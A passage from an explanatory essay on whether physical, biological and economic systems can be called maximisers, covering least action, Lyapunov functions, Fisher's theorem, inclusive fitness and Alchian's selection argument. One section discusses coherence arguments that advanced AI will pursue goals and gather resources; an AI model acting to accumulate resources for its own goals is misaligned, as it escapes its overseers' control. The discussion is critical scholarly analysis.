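The actual rates dissipate the most, which requires the first process to run slightly backwards. Higher rates would dissipate more, but the store couldn't supply the energy. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the processes would turn 17 units into heat while the store released only 8.

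To turn this into a driven system, let a motor hold *b* at 1, and suppose that no stored energy is being released. The dissipation is now 3*a*² + 3*a* + 2. It equals 2 when *a* is 0 or −1, and its lowest value is 1.25, at *a* = −½, where the first process settles. The formula for dissipation is the same as before, but we are now comparing all the rates compatible with the motor, instead of all the rates that balance the energy budget, as we did for the relaxing system.

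Flachberger and Einkemmer show the switch in a single simulation of fluid in a square box with a sliding lid. After the lid starts moving, the dissipation falls steadily to the lowest value possible at that lid speed, though it is neither a maximum nor a minimum while the flow is building up. When the lid stops, the fluid dissipates its kinetic energy at the maximum rate until it comes to rest.

The rule has exceptions that depend on how the system is driven. If the outside source fixes the forces and not the rates, the maximum also applies to the driven system. "Greatest dissipation" does not mean that the system reaches equilibrium in the shortest possible time, because the statement concerns one instant and takes the system's resistances as given. For example, a lump of wax between two warm plates keeps the thermal resistance of wax, even though it would reach equilibrium faster if it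 conducted heat as well as copper.

Flachberger and Einkemmer end by suggesting, "if only as a question", that a working animal might minimise dissipation, since it keeps its temperature and mass roughly constant, like the driven steady system. Adaptation and evolution release stored energy, so they might maximise dissipation, which would explain why biologists have defended both ideas. But they point out that metabolism runs far from the conditions under which they proved their result. Even if an animal's resting state did minimise dissipation, its behaviour would not be directed at doing so. When an animal gets cold, it shivers, which increases its dissipation and keeps its temperature steady.

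## Can anything be described as maximising something?

The fluid under the sliding lid dissipated the least energy possible while the lid moved and the most possible once the lid stopped, and the same law of friction applied throughout. Physics has many results showing that a system's behaviour maximises or minimises some quantity. One of the oldest helped persuade able scientists that nature has aims.

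### Least time

In 1657 the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat argued that "Nature always acts by the easiest means", meaning the shortest time. QuarkNet (2025), a programme for physics teachers, quotes the remark and notes that the principle covers reflection, straight-line travel and the bending of light at a surface.

Suppose a lamp hangs 1 metre above a pond, and a sensor sits 1 metre below the surface and 1 metre to the side. Light travels through water at about three-quarters of its speed in air. A path with *a* metres in air and *b* metres in water therefore takes as long as this many metres of air:

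*a* + (4/3)*b*

The straight line enters the water 50 centimetres along and scores 2.609. Light takes the quickest path, which enters 59 centimetres along and scores 2.602 because it shortens the slow stretch through the water.

But if you could move the sensor after the light had left the lamp, the light wouldn't turn to follow it the way a homing torpedo would. The lamp shines in every direction, and most of its light misses the sensor. We chose the end point and then asked which ray arrived there. You can trace each ray without knowing where it ends, because the sine of its angle from the vertical in air is always 4/3 of the sine of its angle in water.

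In 1744 Pierre Maupertuis proposed that light minimises a quantity he called the action, which is mass times speed times distance, added up along the path. According to Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Maupertuis followed Newton in thinking that light speeds up in denser materials, and so believed that Fermat had the law of refraction wrong. If light goes 4/3 as fast in water as in air, its action is proportional to *a* + (4/3)*b*, which is Fermat's expression again. Fermat's theory has light minimising time and slowing down in water, but it predicts the same path as Maupertuis's, so nobody could tell from the bend which quantity light minimised, if it minimised anything. Fizeau and Foucault settled the question of speed two centuries after Fermat by measuring it.

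### The expense of nature

Maupertuis called action "the true expense of Nature" and thought that the Creator had given nature the goal of spending as little of it as possible. Veldman argues that this idea failed because nobody could turn it into consistent mathematics. An expense needs a zero, and a difference between spending and receiving. But Leonhard Euler, who supported Maupertuis, noticed that changing the sign of the action or adding a constant to it makes no difference. Action is mass times speed times distance, and distance is speed times time, so action is also mass times speed squared, added up over time. Leibniz had held that mass times speed squared is conserved, so the critic Patrick d'Arcy could ask whether nature was economising on this quantity or conserving it.

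Maupertuis needed three versions of his principle of least action, for light, for collisions and for bodies at rest. The version for bodies at rest gives the point where a lever balances, though the experimenter puts the fulcrum there.

D'Arcy and Jean d'Alembert raised a further problem with curved mirrors. In a round room with mirrored walls and a radius of 10 metres, light can travel between two points 5 metres either side of the centre by bouncing off the wall midway between them, a journey of 22.4 metres. Light doesn't take the route that bounces 30 degrees further round, though it is only 21.9 metres. It also takes the shortest one-bounce route, which is 20 metres and goes straight out to the wall behind one of the points and back. So light takes the longest and the shortest one-bounce routes, but none of those in between.

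Some people still read a preference into Fermat's principle. Martyushev (2007), in *Do nonequilibrium processes have features in common?*, starts from the idea that nature takes the easiest paths and ends with maximum entropy production. Entropy production is a force times a flow, so if the force is fixed, the largest flow produces the most entropy. He offers a short proof that the largest possible flow is the one that occurs. If every flow is measured relative to the largest, the others become negative, and a negative flow would break the second law. But the second law concerns the entropy a process actually produces, which doesn't depend on where we set the zero for flow. A wire carrying 2 amps still heats up if we measure its current relative to 3 amps.

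### One step at a time

Physicists now mostly use a different action, named after William Rowan Hamilton, which is kinetic energy minus potential energy, added up over the time the motion takes. Suppose you throw a 1-kilogram ball straight up and catch it 2 seconds later, and that gravity adds 10 metres per second of downward speed every second. To find the ball's height *h* at the halfway point, replace its flight with two straight steps, one second up and one second down. The kinetic energy contributes *h*² and the potential energy 10*h*, so

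action = *h*² − 10*h*

This is −24 at 4 metres, −25 at 5 metres and −24 at 6 metres. It is smallest at 5 metres, where the ball really is after one second.

The action is smallest where 2*h* = 10. The ball's velocity changes from *h* upwards to *h* downwards between the two steps, a change of 2*h*. The condition for least action is therefore Newton's law for this ball, that gravity changes its velocity by 10 metres per second in a second. If you cut the flight into a thousand steps, least action gives the same law at every join, and each condition involves only the steps on either side. So you can calculate the whole flight from the throw, without mentioning where the ball will end up.

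Stephen Wolfram observes in *A New Kind of Science* that whenever a physical system satisfies an implicit equation, one can view the constraint as a kind of purpose. He prefers explicit rules that lead from each state to the next. For the ball, both forms describe the same physics, so choosing between them can't give the ball a purpose or take one away.

The action doesn't even have to be least. As Tel Aviv University's *Answer to the Question 10/02* notes, deriving Newton's laws requires only that it be stationary, meaning that a tiny change to the path makes no difference to first order. A weight bobbing on a spring shows what can happen. Follow its real motion for *t* seconds, then consider a false path that strays from the real one in *n* humps of height *A*, alternately to either side. For a weight of mass *m* that takes *T* seconds to bob down and up, Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When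 action is not least*, derive a formula that gives

change in action = (*mA*²*t*/4) × [(*nπ*/*t*)² − (2*π*/*T*)²]

Let *T*, the time of a full bob, be 2 seconds. If you follow the weight for half a second, every such change raises the action, so the real path has the least action. If you follow it for a second and a half, a change with one hump lowers the action and one with two humps raises it, so the real path is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The switch comes when the physicist chooses to watch for longer than one second, half the time of a full bob, and nothing happens to the spring at that moment.

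Gray and Taylor also show that this action is never a true maximum. They say people make the same mistake about light, whose travel time is never a true maximum either. The 22.4-metre route in the mirrored room is the longest only among nearby routes made of two straight lines, since a route with added wiggles would be longer.

### Things that settle down

A quantity that falls steadily is just as easy to find. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove, without solving a system's equations, that the system will settle. You look for a function of the system's state that is lowest at rest and falls along every other motion. For a marble in a bowl with friction, the energy is such a function. For the relaxing systems that Flachberger and Einkemmer describe, the stored free energy is.

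If a system settles quickly enough, you can always construct a Lyapunov function for it by adding up the square of its distance from rest at every moment from now on. The total falls as time passes because there is less left to add. Mathematicians later proved that, under mild conditions, any resting state to which a system reliably returns has a Lyapunov function.

A single process can steadily reduce many different quantities, and those quantities can rank the same states differently. Suppose two identical cups of tea are cooling in a kitchen, one *x* degrees warmer than the room and the other *y*. Both *x*² + *y*² and *x*² + 5*y*² fall throughout. In one possible state, only the first cup is warm, by 30 degrees. In another, only the second is, by 20. The first function equals 900 and 400 in these states, so the second state would be closer to the goal if the goal were to minimise that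 function. The other function equals 900 and 2,000, which reverses the ranking, and nothing about the cooling favours either ranking.

A system that settles will have a Lyapunov function whether or not it is directed at an end, so finding one is very weak evidence of purpose. Some directed systems do have one, such as the program that finds √2. A Lyapunov function does rule out going in circles, because a quantity that always falls can't return to an earlier value.

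### One for what it does, zero for the rest

Preferences can go in circles as well. Suppose a man pays £1 to swap his tea for coffee, £1 to swap the coffee for cocoa and £1 to swap the cocoa for tea. He has his tea back and is £3 poorer. No utility function that scores only drinks can describe his choices, since coffee would have to score above tea, cocoa above coffee and tea above cocoa.

The difficulty disappears if the function can score whole histories:

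*U*(history, action) = 1 if the system takes that action after that history, and 0 if not

The man scores 1 for every swap and would have scored 0 for keeping his money, so he maximises this function perfectly. A stopped clock does the same with a function that scores 1 for staying still and 0 for moving. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) warns that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour when applied to histories. Restricting the options without changing the utility function can give much the same result. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* mentions "cheese-craving stones". A stone can't move, so it already gets as much cheese as it can.

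In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah used the construction against a common argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a very capable system will avoid sure losses like the tea drinker's. "Coherence theorems" are supposed to show that such a system acts as if it were maximising expected utility, and so it will pursue some goal and gather resources for it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises Shah's answer: every behaviour maximises some utility function, but not every behaviour is goal-directed. A robot that only twitches because its motors are wired to a random number generator maximises the function that gives 1 to each twitch it makes, but it won't stockpile spare parts to twitch for longer. Shah didn't conclude that AI systems will lack goals. He thought that the theorems give no reason to expect goals, so any reason must come from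 facts about how people build the systems.

The *Comment* accepts that the argument is sound but holds that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One way to look for that connection is to restrict what the utility function may count. Suppose it may score only outcomes, such as which drink the man has and how much money. This alone doesn't rule him out as a maximiser, because he might like having less money, and a function that gives every outcome the same score fits everybody. But if we also assume that he always prefers having an extra pound, no function fits him, so calling someone a maximiser then rules out some behaviour.

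Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments permit any behaviour but still reveal a pressure towards goals. The tea drinker shows how this might work. If he wants money for something else, he has a reason to stop swapping, and if he never stops, he will run out of money and others will do the buying. This is plausible, but it assumes that he already wants something or that competition removes people who waste resources. Shah could accept both assumptions as further facts about the world.

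*There are no coherence theorems* rejects an earlier step in the argument. It denies that any theorem shows that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility must risk choosing a strategy that another available strategy beats. For example, a woman might have no preference between a job in Leeds and a job in Cardiff, and still have none when the Leeds salary rises by £100, even though she prefers Leeds with the £100 to Leeds without it. No single scale can represent her preferences, because both Leeds offers would have to tie with Cardiff and therefore with each other. But she can avoid losing out by never taking a job that is worse than one she has turned down.

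This is compatible with Shah's claim that every agent fits some utility function. The claim is true of functions that score whole histories, but because every agent fits one, we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that she does. We would learn something if she fitted a function that scores only jobs, but the woman need not fit one to avoid ever taking a worse job than she could have had.

### The intentional stance

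Another restriction is to require that the utility function have a short description. The trivial utility function for a thermostat has to list every time the thermostat switches, so it is as long as the record of the thermostat's behaviour, and you can't write it until you have that record. "Keep the room near 20 degrees" is much shorter and also applies to what the thermostat will do tomorrow.

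Dennett gave the strongest defence of taking such descriptions seriously. He imagined a Martian who could predict people by calculating the motion of every particle in them. A woman answers the telephone, and her husband says he is bringing his boss home for dinner. Anyone who overhears can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out. The Martian could predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation, and would be amazed that a human managed it from a few words. Dennett thought the human had noticed a real pattern that the Martian had missed. He held that having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way.

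He also saw that his test must exclude some things. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. That predicts that the lectern will stay put, which we already knew.

A dropped stone and a thermostat show the difference, if we roughly measure a description's length by how many numbers it needs. Suppose the stone falls from 20 metres. The mechanical description needs two numbers, the height and the 10 metres per second of speed that the stone gains every second. From these you can work out that it lands after 2 seconds. You could instead say that the stone wants to be as low as possible, but you would still need the same two numbers to work out when it lands, so the goal only makes the description longer. And if a ledge sticks out halfway down, the goal suggests that the stone will move off it, when in fact it stays there.

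Suppose it is 0 degrees outside a room whose thermostat switches, as before, at 19 and 21 degrees. To predict the room's temperature mechanically, you need five numbers: the two switching points, the temperature outside, the strength of the furnace and the rate at which the room loses heat. The furnace can add 8 degrees an hour. At 20 degrees, the room loses 4 degrees an hour with the windows shut and 7 with one open, so the furnace can keep up in both cases. If we describe the system as having the goal of staying between 19 and 21 degrees, we need only those two numbers to predict the temperature correctly in both cases, and we don't have to measure the draught. Only the mechanical description predicts that the room will settle at 16 degrees with two windows open. The room would then lose 10 degrees an hour at 20 degrees, so the furnace runs without stopping, and the temperature settles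 at 16 degrees because the room loses 8 degrees an hour there, as much as the furnace adds.

| Description | Numbers needed | Undisturbed | Small disturbance | Large disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone, mechanical | 2 | Right | Right (ledge) | – |
| Stone, goal | 2, plus the goal | Right | Wrong (ledge) | – |
| Thermostat, mechanical | 5 | Right | Right (one window) | Right (two windows) |
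| Thermostat, goal | 2 | Right | Right (one window) | Wrong (two windows) |

If you only wanted to predict the thermostat's switch, the rule "heat when it's cold" would be as short as any goal. The goal is better for predicting how warm the room will be. It would also still apply if a heat pump replaced the furnace, whereas some of the numbers in a mechanical description would change.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats talk of goals as a perspective that an observer can choose to take, not as an inherent property of a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle. An observer can describe the stone as wanting to be low, but that description does not affect whether the stone gets off the ledge.

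The principle of least action is a harder case for Dennett than the lectern, because it is a very short description that predicts very well. But Newton's law gives the same predictions from the same facts, so saying that the ball is economising tells us nothing more about the ball.

An optimising description explains something only if the quantity and the available options are named before anyone sees what the system does, and only if some behaviour would be incompatible with it. An economist who says that firms act as if they maximised profit, for instance, should be able to describe a firm that doesn't. The description should also predict new cases correctly when a mechanical account would need more information, as it did when the first window opened. Even then, the goal alone doesn't explain why the room stayed warm, because that depended on a sensor linking the furnace to the temperature.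 If you put a candle under the sensor, the furnace will stay off and the room will go cold.

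## Does natural selection maximise fitness?

Biologists who say that natural selection maximises fitness name the quantity in advance, at least roughly. An organism's fitness is the number of surviving offspring it leaves, and a type's fitness is the average for organisms of that type. Many ecologists take the claim for granted. Most population geneticists, who study how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify it, as Birch (2015) reports in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Much of the disagreement is about a theorem that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930.

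### Fisher's theorem

Suppose a meadow holds equal numbers of two kinds of annual plant, and both breed true. One kind leaves 3 seedlings per plant and the other leaves 1, so mean fitness is 2. In the next generation, three-quarters of the plants are the first kind, and mean fitness is 2.5. The initial variance in fitness, the average squared distance from the mean, was 1. The rise of 0.5 is that variance divided by the initial mean.

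Fisher's theorem is a general version of this result. He measured fitness as a growth rate and let births and deaths happen continuously, which removes the division:

rate of change of mean fitness due to selection = additive genetic variance in fitness

In symbols, ∂ₛ*M*/∂*t* = *V*ₐ, where *M* is mean fitness and the subscript *s* marks the part of the change due to selection.

The word "additive" matters when organisms have two parents, because offspring inherit a new combination of genes rather than the one that worked well for a parent. To find the additive variance, you give each gene a fixed average effect on fitness, choosing the effects that best fit the population, and predict each individual's fitness by adding up the effects of its genes. The additive variance is the variance of these predictions.

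A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to prove that mean fitness never falls. Most geneticists read it this way for forty years and concluded that it held only under special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that Fisher was right and that his readers had overlooked the words "due to selection", which Fisher himself often left out. On Price's reading, the total change in mean fitness has two parts. The first comes from changes in gene frequencies, with each gene keeping the average effect it had at the start. The second comes from changes in the environment, which includes weather, crowding, other species and even the other genes in the population.

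Price had good evidence for this. Fisher wrote that mean fitness could not stay much above zero, since a species with a high growth rate would soon overrun the earth, so he can't have believed that it rises for ever. Ewens (1989) took up Price's reading in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, and specialists now generally accept that the theorem is true in this sense.

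### Selection that lowers fitness

Imagine animals that pair off at random once in their lives and then breed. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Game theorists call this pattern of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. Offspring take after their parents, and a share *p* of the population cooperates. The average numbers of offspring are then

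cooperators: 3*p*
defectors: 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*
everyone: *p* × 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 + 4*p*) = 1 + 3*p* − *p*²

Defectors have higher fitness than cooperators whatever *p* is, so cooperators become rarer in every generation. But mean fitness is highest when everyone cooperates and lowest when nobody does. If 1 animal in 100 defects at the start, fewer than 1 in 100 cooperates 13 generations later, and mean fitness has fallen from almost 3 to almost 1.

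The table follows a population that starts with equal numbers and splits each change in the mean as Fisher did.

| Generation | Cooperators | Mean offspring | Change due to selection | Change due to environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.25 | +0.25 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.89 | +0.21 | −0.60 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.50 | +0.13 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.18 | +0.06 | −0.21 |

In the first generation, cooperators average 1.5 offspring and defectors 3. If those numbers stayed the same, the larger share of defectors in the second generation would raise the mean by 0.25, which is again the variance divided by the mean. But the defectors now have fewer cooperators to exploit, and that lowers the mean by 0.61. The theorem holds in every row even though mean fitness falls. Price wrote that the "constant improving tendency of natural selection does not necessarily get anywhere" by any fixed standard,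 because each step improves fitness for conditions that have just passed.

Mean fitness therefore has no general tendency to increase under selection, and a population can settle where it is as low as possible. According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), the popular version holds when interactions are symmetric, meaning that each partner gets the same from a meeting. The prisoner's dilemma isn't symmetric, because one animal can leave 5 offspring while the other leaves none. The interaction between two versions of a gene in one body is symmetric, because they live or die together.

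The sickle-cell variant is the standard example. One copy protects against malaria, and two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with no copy survive to have children, everyone with one copy does, and nobody with two does. If people mate at random, selection brings the variant to one-sixth of all copies of the gene and holds it there. Average survival is then 83 per cent, which is a constrained maximum because it is the highest that random mating allows.

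Natural selection doesn't always increase mean fitness, even under simple conditions. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran described a model in which fitness depends on two genes at different places on the chromosomes. Mean fitness falls in this model, even though each genotype's fitness stays constant, because successful parents pass on their genes but not their combinations of genes.

Selection can also produce cycles. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak matings with the females of orange ones, and blue males guard their mates well enough to keep yellow ones out. Each colour becomes common and then gives way to the one that beats it. A quantity that depends only on the mix of colours cannot always rise, because it returns to its earlier value when the mix does. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) argues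 that fitness in nature almost always depends on how common each type is, so evolution is not optimisation in general, though some special games behave exactly like it. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) looks for a quantity other than mean fitness that is not expected to fall, at least when selection is weak.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, defends the idea that Fisher's first part captures what selection does before other things interfere. Frank compares selection to gravity, which we can isolate as a force even though a body's path also depends on friction and on where it started. Birch objects that selection often changes the average effects of genes too. In the table, selection alone made cooperators scarce, yet the harm this did appears in the environment column. Frank accepts that the two camps have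 not resolved their disagreement and recommends understanding both.

The comparison with gravity is better than Birch's objection suggests. A skydiver's fall causes the drag that slows it, and physicists still count weight and drag as separate forces. But they can't predict the skydiver's speed from weight alone. Similarly, a claim about maximising mean fitness concerns where the population goes, so it has to account for both the effect of selection and the other effects on mean fitness.

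### The organism as maximiser

Once every animal defects, the population's mean fitness is at its lowest, but each animal is doing as well as it can. An animal that switched to cooperating would leave no offspring instead of one. Perhaps individuals, rather than populations, maximise fitness. The British biologist Alan Grafen has spent decades trying to make this idea precise in what he calls the formal Darwinism project.

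His quantity is inclusive fitness, which W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. An animal's inclusive fitness includes its own offspring and the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, weighted by how closely related they are to it. It leaves out the effects of unusual help that the animal receives. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its sister can raise three more. Full sisters have a relatedness of one-half, so the three extra chicks count as 1.5. This is more than the one chick lost, so selection favours helping.

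Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, connects two kinds of mathematics. One describes how genes become commoner or rarer. The other is an optimisation problem, in which an imaginary decision-maker picks the best available way of behaving. He proves four links between them:

1. If every individual behaves optimally, there are no differences for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread.
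2. If all fall short by the same amount, there are still no differences, but a better alternative would spread if it appeared.
3. If some do better than others, each gene's frequency changes in proportion to how strongly the gene goes with success.
4. If there are no differences and no alternative would spread, then everyone is behaving optimally.

Grafen thinks the links broadly support the belief that organisms come to act *as if* they were maximising inclusive fitness. He doesn't claim that mean fitness rises, which he regards as a common misunderstanding of what biologists mean. His proof assumes that the effects of social behaviour add up and that a behaviour's success doesn't depend on how common it is, so it doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma.

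Birch's main criticism is that we can't tell from the links where evolution stops. The sickle-cell gene is an example. At the stable point, only 28 per cent of people have exactly one copy. The others are less likely to survive, so fitness varies, yet the gene's frequency stays at one-sixth. If everyone had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best constitution available, so by Grafen's definitions there would be nothing for selection to do. But a quarter of their children would have two copies and a quarter none, and average survival would drop from 100 per cent to 70. Grafen has drawn attention to such cases himself.

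One reply is that the stable point is only a temporary stop. A mutation that protected against malaria without causing disease would spread, and the population would leave that point. The German biologist Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several such stops before its last one. This is plausible for traits that have had a long time to evolve in steady conditions, but whether the right mutation arrives depends on history, and no theorem can guarantee it.

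Frequency dependence is the harder problem. In *Formal Darwinism*, Sarkar thinks it implausible that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness in such cases. *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization* shows that when effects aren't additive, one can still construct a function for individuals to maximise, but it no longer equals fitness. The claim that individuals maximise something is then safer but less informative, since nobody knew in advance what the quantity was.

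Biologists who agree that organisms look like maximisers still disagree about what they maximise. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions have proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help an animal receives. They imagine a species that breeds in pairs, in which one member must help the other to raise two young. If inclusive fitness ignores all offspring that depend on help, an animal that chooses to breed has a fitness of zero, while one that helps a distant cousin has a higher fitness, which is absurd. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, agree that this result is absurd but attribute it to a misreading of Hamilton, who meant to remove only the effects of help that departs from the population's average. They add that folk inclusive fitness counts some offspring twice, so it gives right answers only where two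 errors cancel out.

### Which agent?

The philosopher Samir Okasha thinks much of the confusion comes from mixing two ways of talking. Biologists may treat an organism as an agent, for instance by saying that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it. They may also treat natural selection itself as the agent, as if it were choosing among designs. According to Wilson's review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha defends the first way of talking and thinks the second often misleads.

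The prisoner's dilemma supports him. If we imagine each animal trying to leave as many offspring as it can, we correctly predict that it will defect. We would wrongly predict that selection will preserve the cooperators if we imagined it trying to raise the population's fitness.

Okasha holds that treating an organism as an agent requires what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal. Some flowering plants don't meet this condition. Their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, usually pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. A mitochondrial gene that stops the plant from making pollen can therefore spread if it leads the plant to make a few more seeds, even though the plant then passes on fewer copies of most of its other genes. Asking what the plant is trying to achieve would not explain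 why it makes no pollen. Wilson replies that people have conflicting purposes too and we still call them agents, so unity must be a matter of degree.

Okasha concludes that no theorem justifies a general claim that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists have to make the case trait by trait. Gardner (2019) complains that this neglects how biologists use the idea. In Gardner's view, treating organisms as agents is justified because it helps biologists produce hypotheses they can test.

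### Dung flies

Geoff Parker's work on yellow dung flies is a well-known test of this kind. A male who copulates for longer fertilises more of the female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his next mating. Finding a female and guarding her while she lays takes about 156 minutes. Parker calculated that a male would fertilise the most eggs per minute by copulating for 41 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36.

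Eggs per minute is a proxy for fitness. As *Optimality Explanations* points out, most models of this kind use something easier to measure than fitness, such as the energy an animal takes in. The models also leave out genetics. According to Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, the rationale is that selection will overcome genetic obstacles when a trait matters enough.

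Parker and Maynard Smith (1990), in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology*, argued that such a model is meant to test whether the biologist has understood the constraints, not to show that animals are optimal. On this view, the missing five minutes are a reason to look for a constraint that the model omits. With enough added constraints, anything the flies did would count as best, but Parker measured the search time and the fertilisation curve separately from the length of copulation, so the prediction could have been far off. The model also makes predictions about other places, such as that males should copulate for longer where females are harder to find.

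Selection maximises fitness only under special conditions, so Birch suggests that when a trait is close to the best available, biologists can ask which of those conditions held in its past. This seems the right way to use both the ecologists' successes and the geneticists' doubts. It gives up the principle that selection always maximises fitness, but that principle had little support.

### Wanting sweetness, wanting children

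None of this shows that a dung fly wants offspring, because the model would be just as accurate if the fly had some internal timer that selection had set near the best value. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides made this point about people in the early 1990s. In their view, organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness maximisers. They carry out the responses that helped their ancestors to reproduce, even when those responses no longer have that effect. A reed warbler, for example, will work all day to feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest.

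In humans, for example, a taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, which gave them energy and helped them raise children. On a selected-effect account, the function of the taste is to obtain energy. For most of human history, nobody could have told from people's diets whether they were seeking sweetness, energy or descendants, because eating fruit served all three aims. Diet cola separates these aims because it is sweet but provides almost no energy, and people buy it for that combination.

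Contraception separates sex from children in the same way, and couples don't lose interest in sex when they start using it. Many people do want children, but they stop at two when they could afford a third, which a fitness maximiser would not do. In countries with sperm banks, a healthy man can father ten or more children whom other people will raise at their own expense. A man who cared above all about leaving offspring would pay to donate, yet the banks have to advertise for donors and often pay them.

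Tooby and Cosmides's view allows for flexible behaviour. Someone who wants sweetness may try three shops or learn to bake. Selection explains why they have the want, but their behaviour is directed at sweetness rather than at leaving offspring. *The sterile society* suggests that organisms work this way because complex goals are too demanding to pursue directly and simple signals are easier to follow. For example, an animal can taste sugar at once even though it can't tell how many grandchildren a meal will bring.

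Some evidence also supports the opposing view. Researchers who study foragers and small farmers often find that they behave much as a fitness maximiser would, for instance in how they choose food or share it with relatives. But both views predict much the same behaviour in conditions like those in which the responses evolved. Diet cola and sperm banks are better tests because our ancestors had neither.

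## Do competition and growth make an economy a maximiser?

The simplest argument that an economy is a maximiser is that output rises nearly every year, so the economy must be optimising output. One of the commenters who argued with Tyler about flowing water had already rejected this inference.

Suppose an hour's work produces £20 worth of goods, and the average worker puts in 2,000 hours a year. A generation later, an hour produces £40, but the average worker puts in only 1,600 hours. Annual output per worker has risen from £40,000 to £64,000, but with the new tools it would have reached £80,000 if people had kept their old hours. Something like this happened in rich countries during the twentieth century, when people took part of the gain from better machines as shorter weeks and longer holidays. You could call the wish for holidays a constraint, but that defends the claim that the economy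 maximises output only in the way that drivers' dislike of queues defended the claim about the bridge.

To show that the economy is directed at output, you would have to block one of the usual routes to higher output and see whether anything made up the loss. For example, if a new law added a week's holiday, you could check whether people worked longer in the other weeks until total output recovered. You could also check whether people take steps that would raise output and do nothing else. Two neighbours who look after their own children could raise the country's measured output by paying each other to swap, and hardly anyone does this. Central banks come closest to correcting a fall in output, since they cut interest rates when it slumps. But they also raise rates to slow spending when prices are climbing too fast, so they can't be aiming at the highest possible output.

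### Positive profits

A better argument starts from firms, because a firm that keeps losing money has to close. In 1950 the American economist Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, used this fact to do without the assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought "maximise your profit" made little sense as advice. Suppose a shopkeeper can choose a site that will earn between £40,000 and £60,000 or one that will earn between nothing and £120,000. The second has the higher average, but either could turn out better, so she can't use the advice to choose between them.

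Alchian argued that a firm survives by making some profit, whether or not it could have made more and whatever its reasons for acting as it did. A race likewise has a winner even if all the runners are loafing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only cars still moving are on that road, and we might credit their drivers with foresight. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will seem to follow them, even though no driver has changed roads.

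A firm's long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss has drawn level. Roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if they left the game to their heirs, about ten would be playing after a thousand. So before we credit good management for a firm lasting a hundred years, we need to know how many firms started out with it.

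Selection can also make an industry respond to a change that none of its firms responds to. Suppose half the bakeries in a town use 6 minutes of labour and 40p of machinery per loaf, and the other half use 3 minutes and 90p. At a wage of £10 an hour, a loaf costs £1.40 in either kind of bakery. If the wage rises to £14, the cost rises to £1.80 in the first kind and £1.60 in the second. With bread at £1.70, the bakeries that use more labour will fail. The town's average use of machinery per loaf will then rise, as textbook economics predicts when wages go up, even if every baker truthfully says that the wage made no difference to how they bake.

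### As if they were maximising

In 1951 Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke made a stronger claim. According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Enke held that when firms compete actively, only those that come close to the best possible position, by luck or by skill, survive in the long run. He concluded that economists could predict how the industry would behave as if every firm knew how to earn the most.

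The bakeries show why this might be so. If bread sells for £1.70 a loaf and bakeries that rely on machinery can make it for £1.60, they earn 10p a loaf, so more of them open until competition brings the price down to £1.60. A baker whose loaf costs £1.61 then loses money, so with enough competition, only the bakeries with the lowest costs can stay in business.

But "best" here means the best that anyone has tried. If a method would cut the cost to £1.30 but no baker has thought of it, the £1.60 bakeries can stay in business indefinitely. Alchian had insisted on this point, since selection can favour only methods that firms actually use.

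Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a business might be guided by "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". If it happens to act as an informed maximiser would, it will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Otherwise it will lose resources. Friedman concluded that this selection helps to justify assuming that firms maximise their returns.

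Random chance doesn't belong on that list, because selection can spread a good way of running a business only if the business keeps to it while it grows. If a baker rolls dice every morning to decide how much bread to make, Monday's profit may pay for a second shop, but the amount each shop bakes on Tuesday will still be random.

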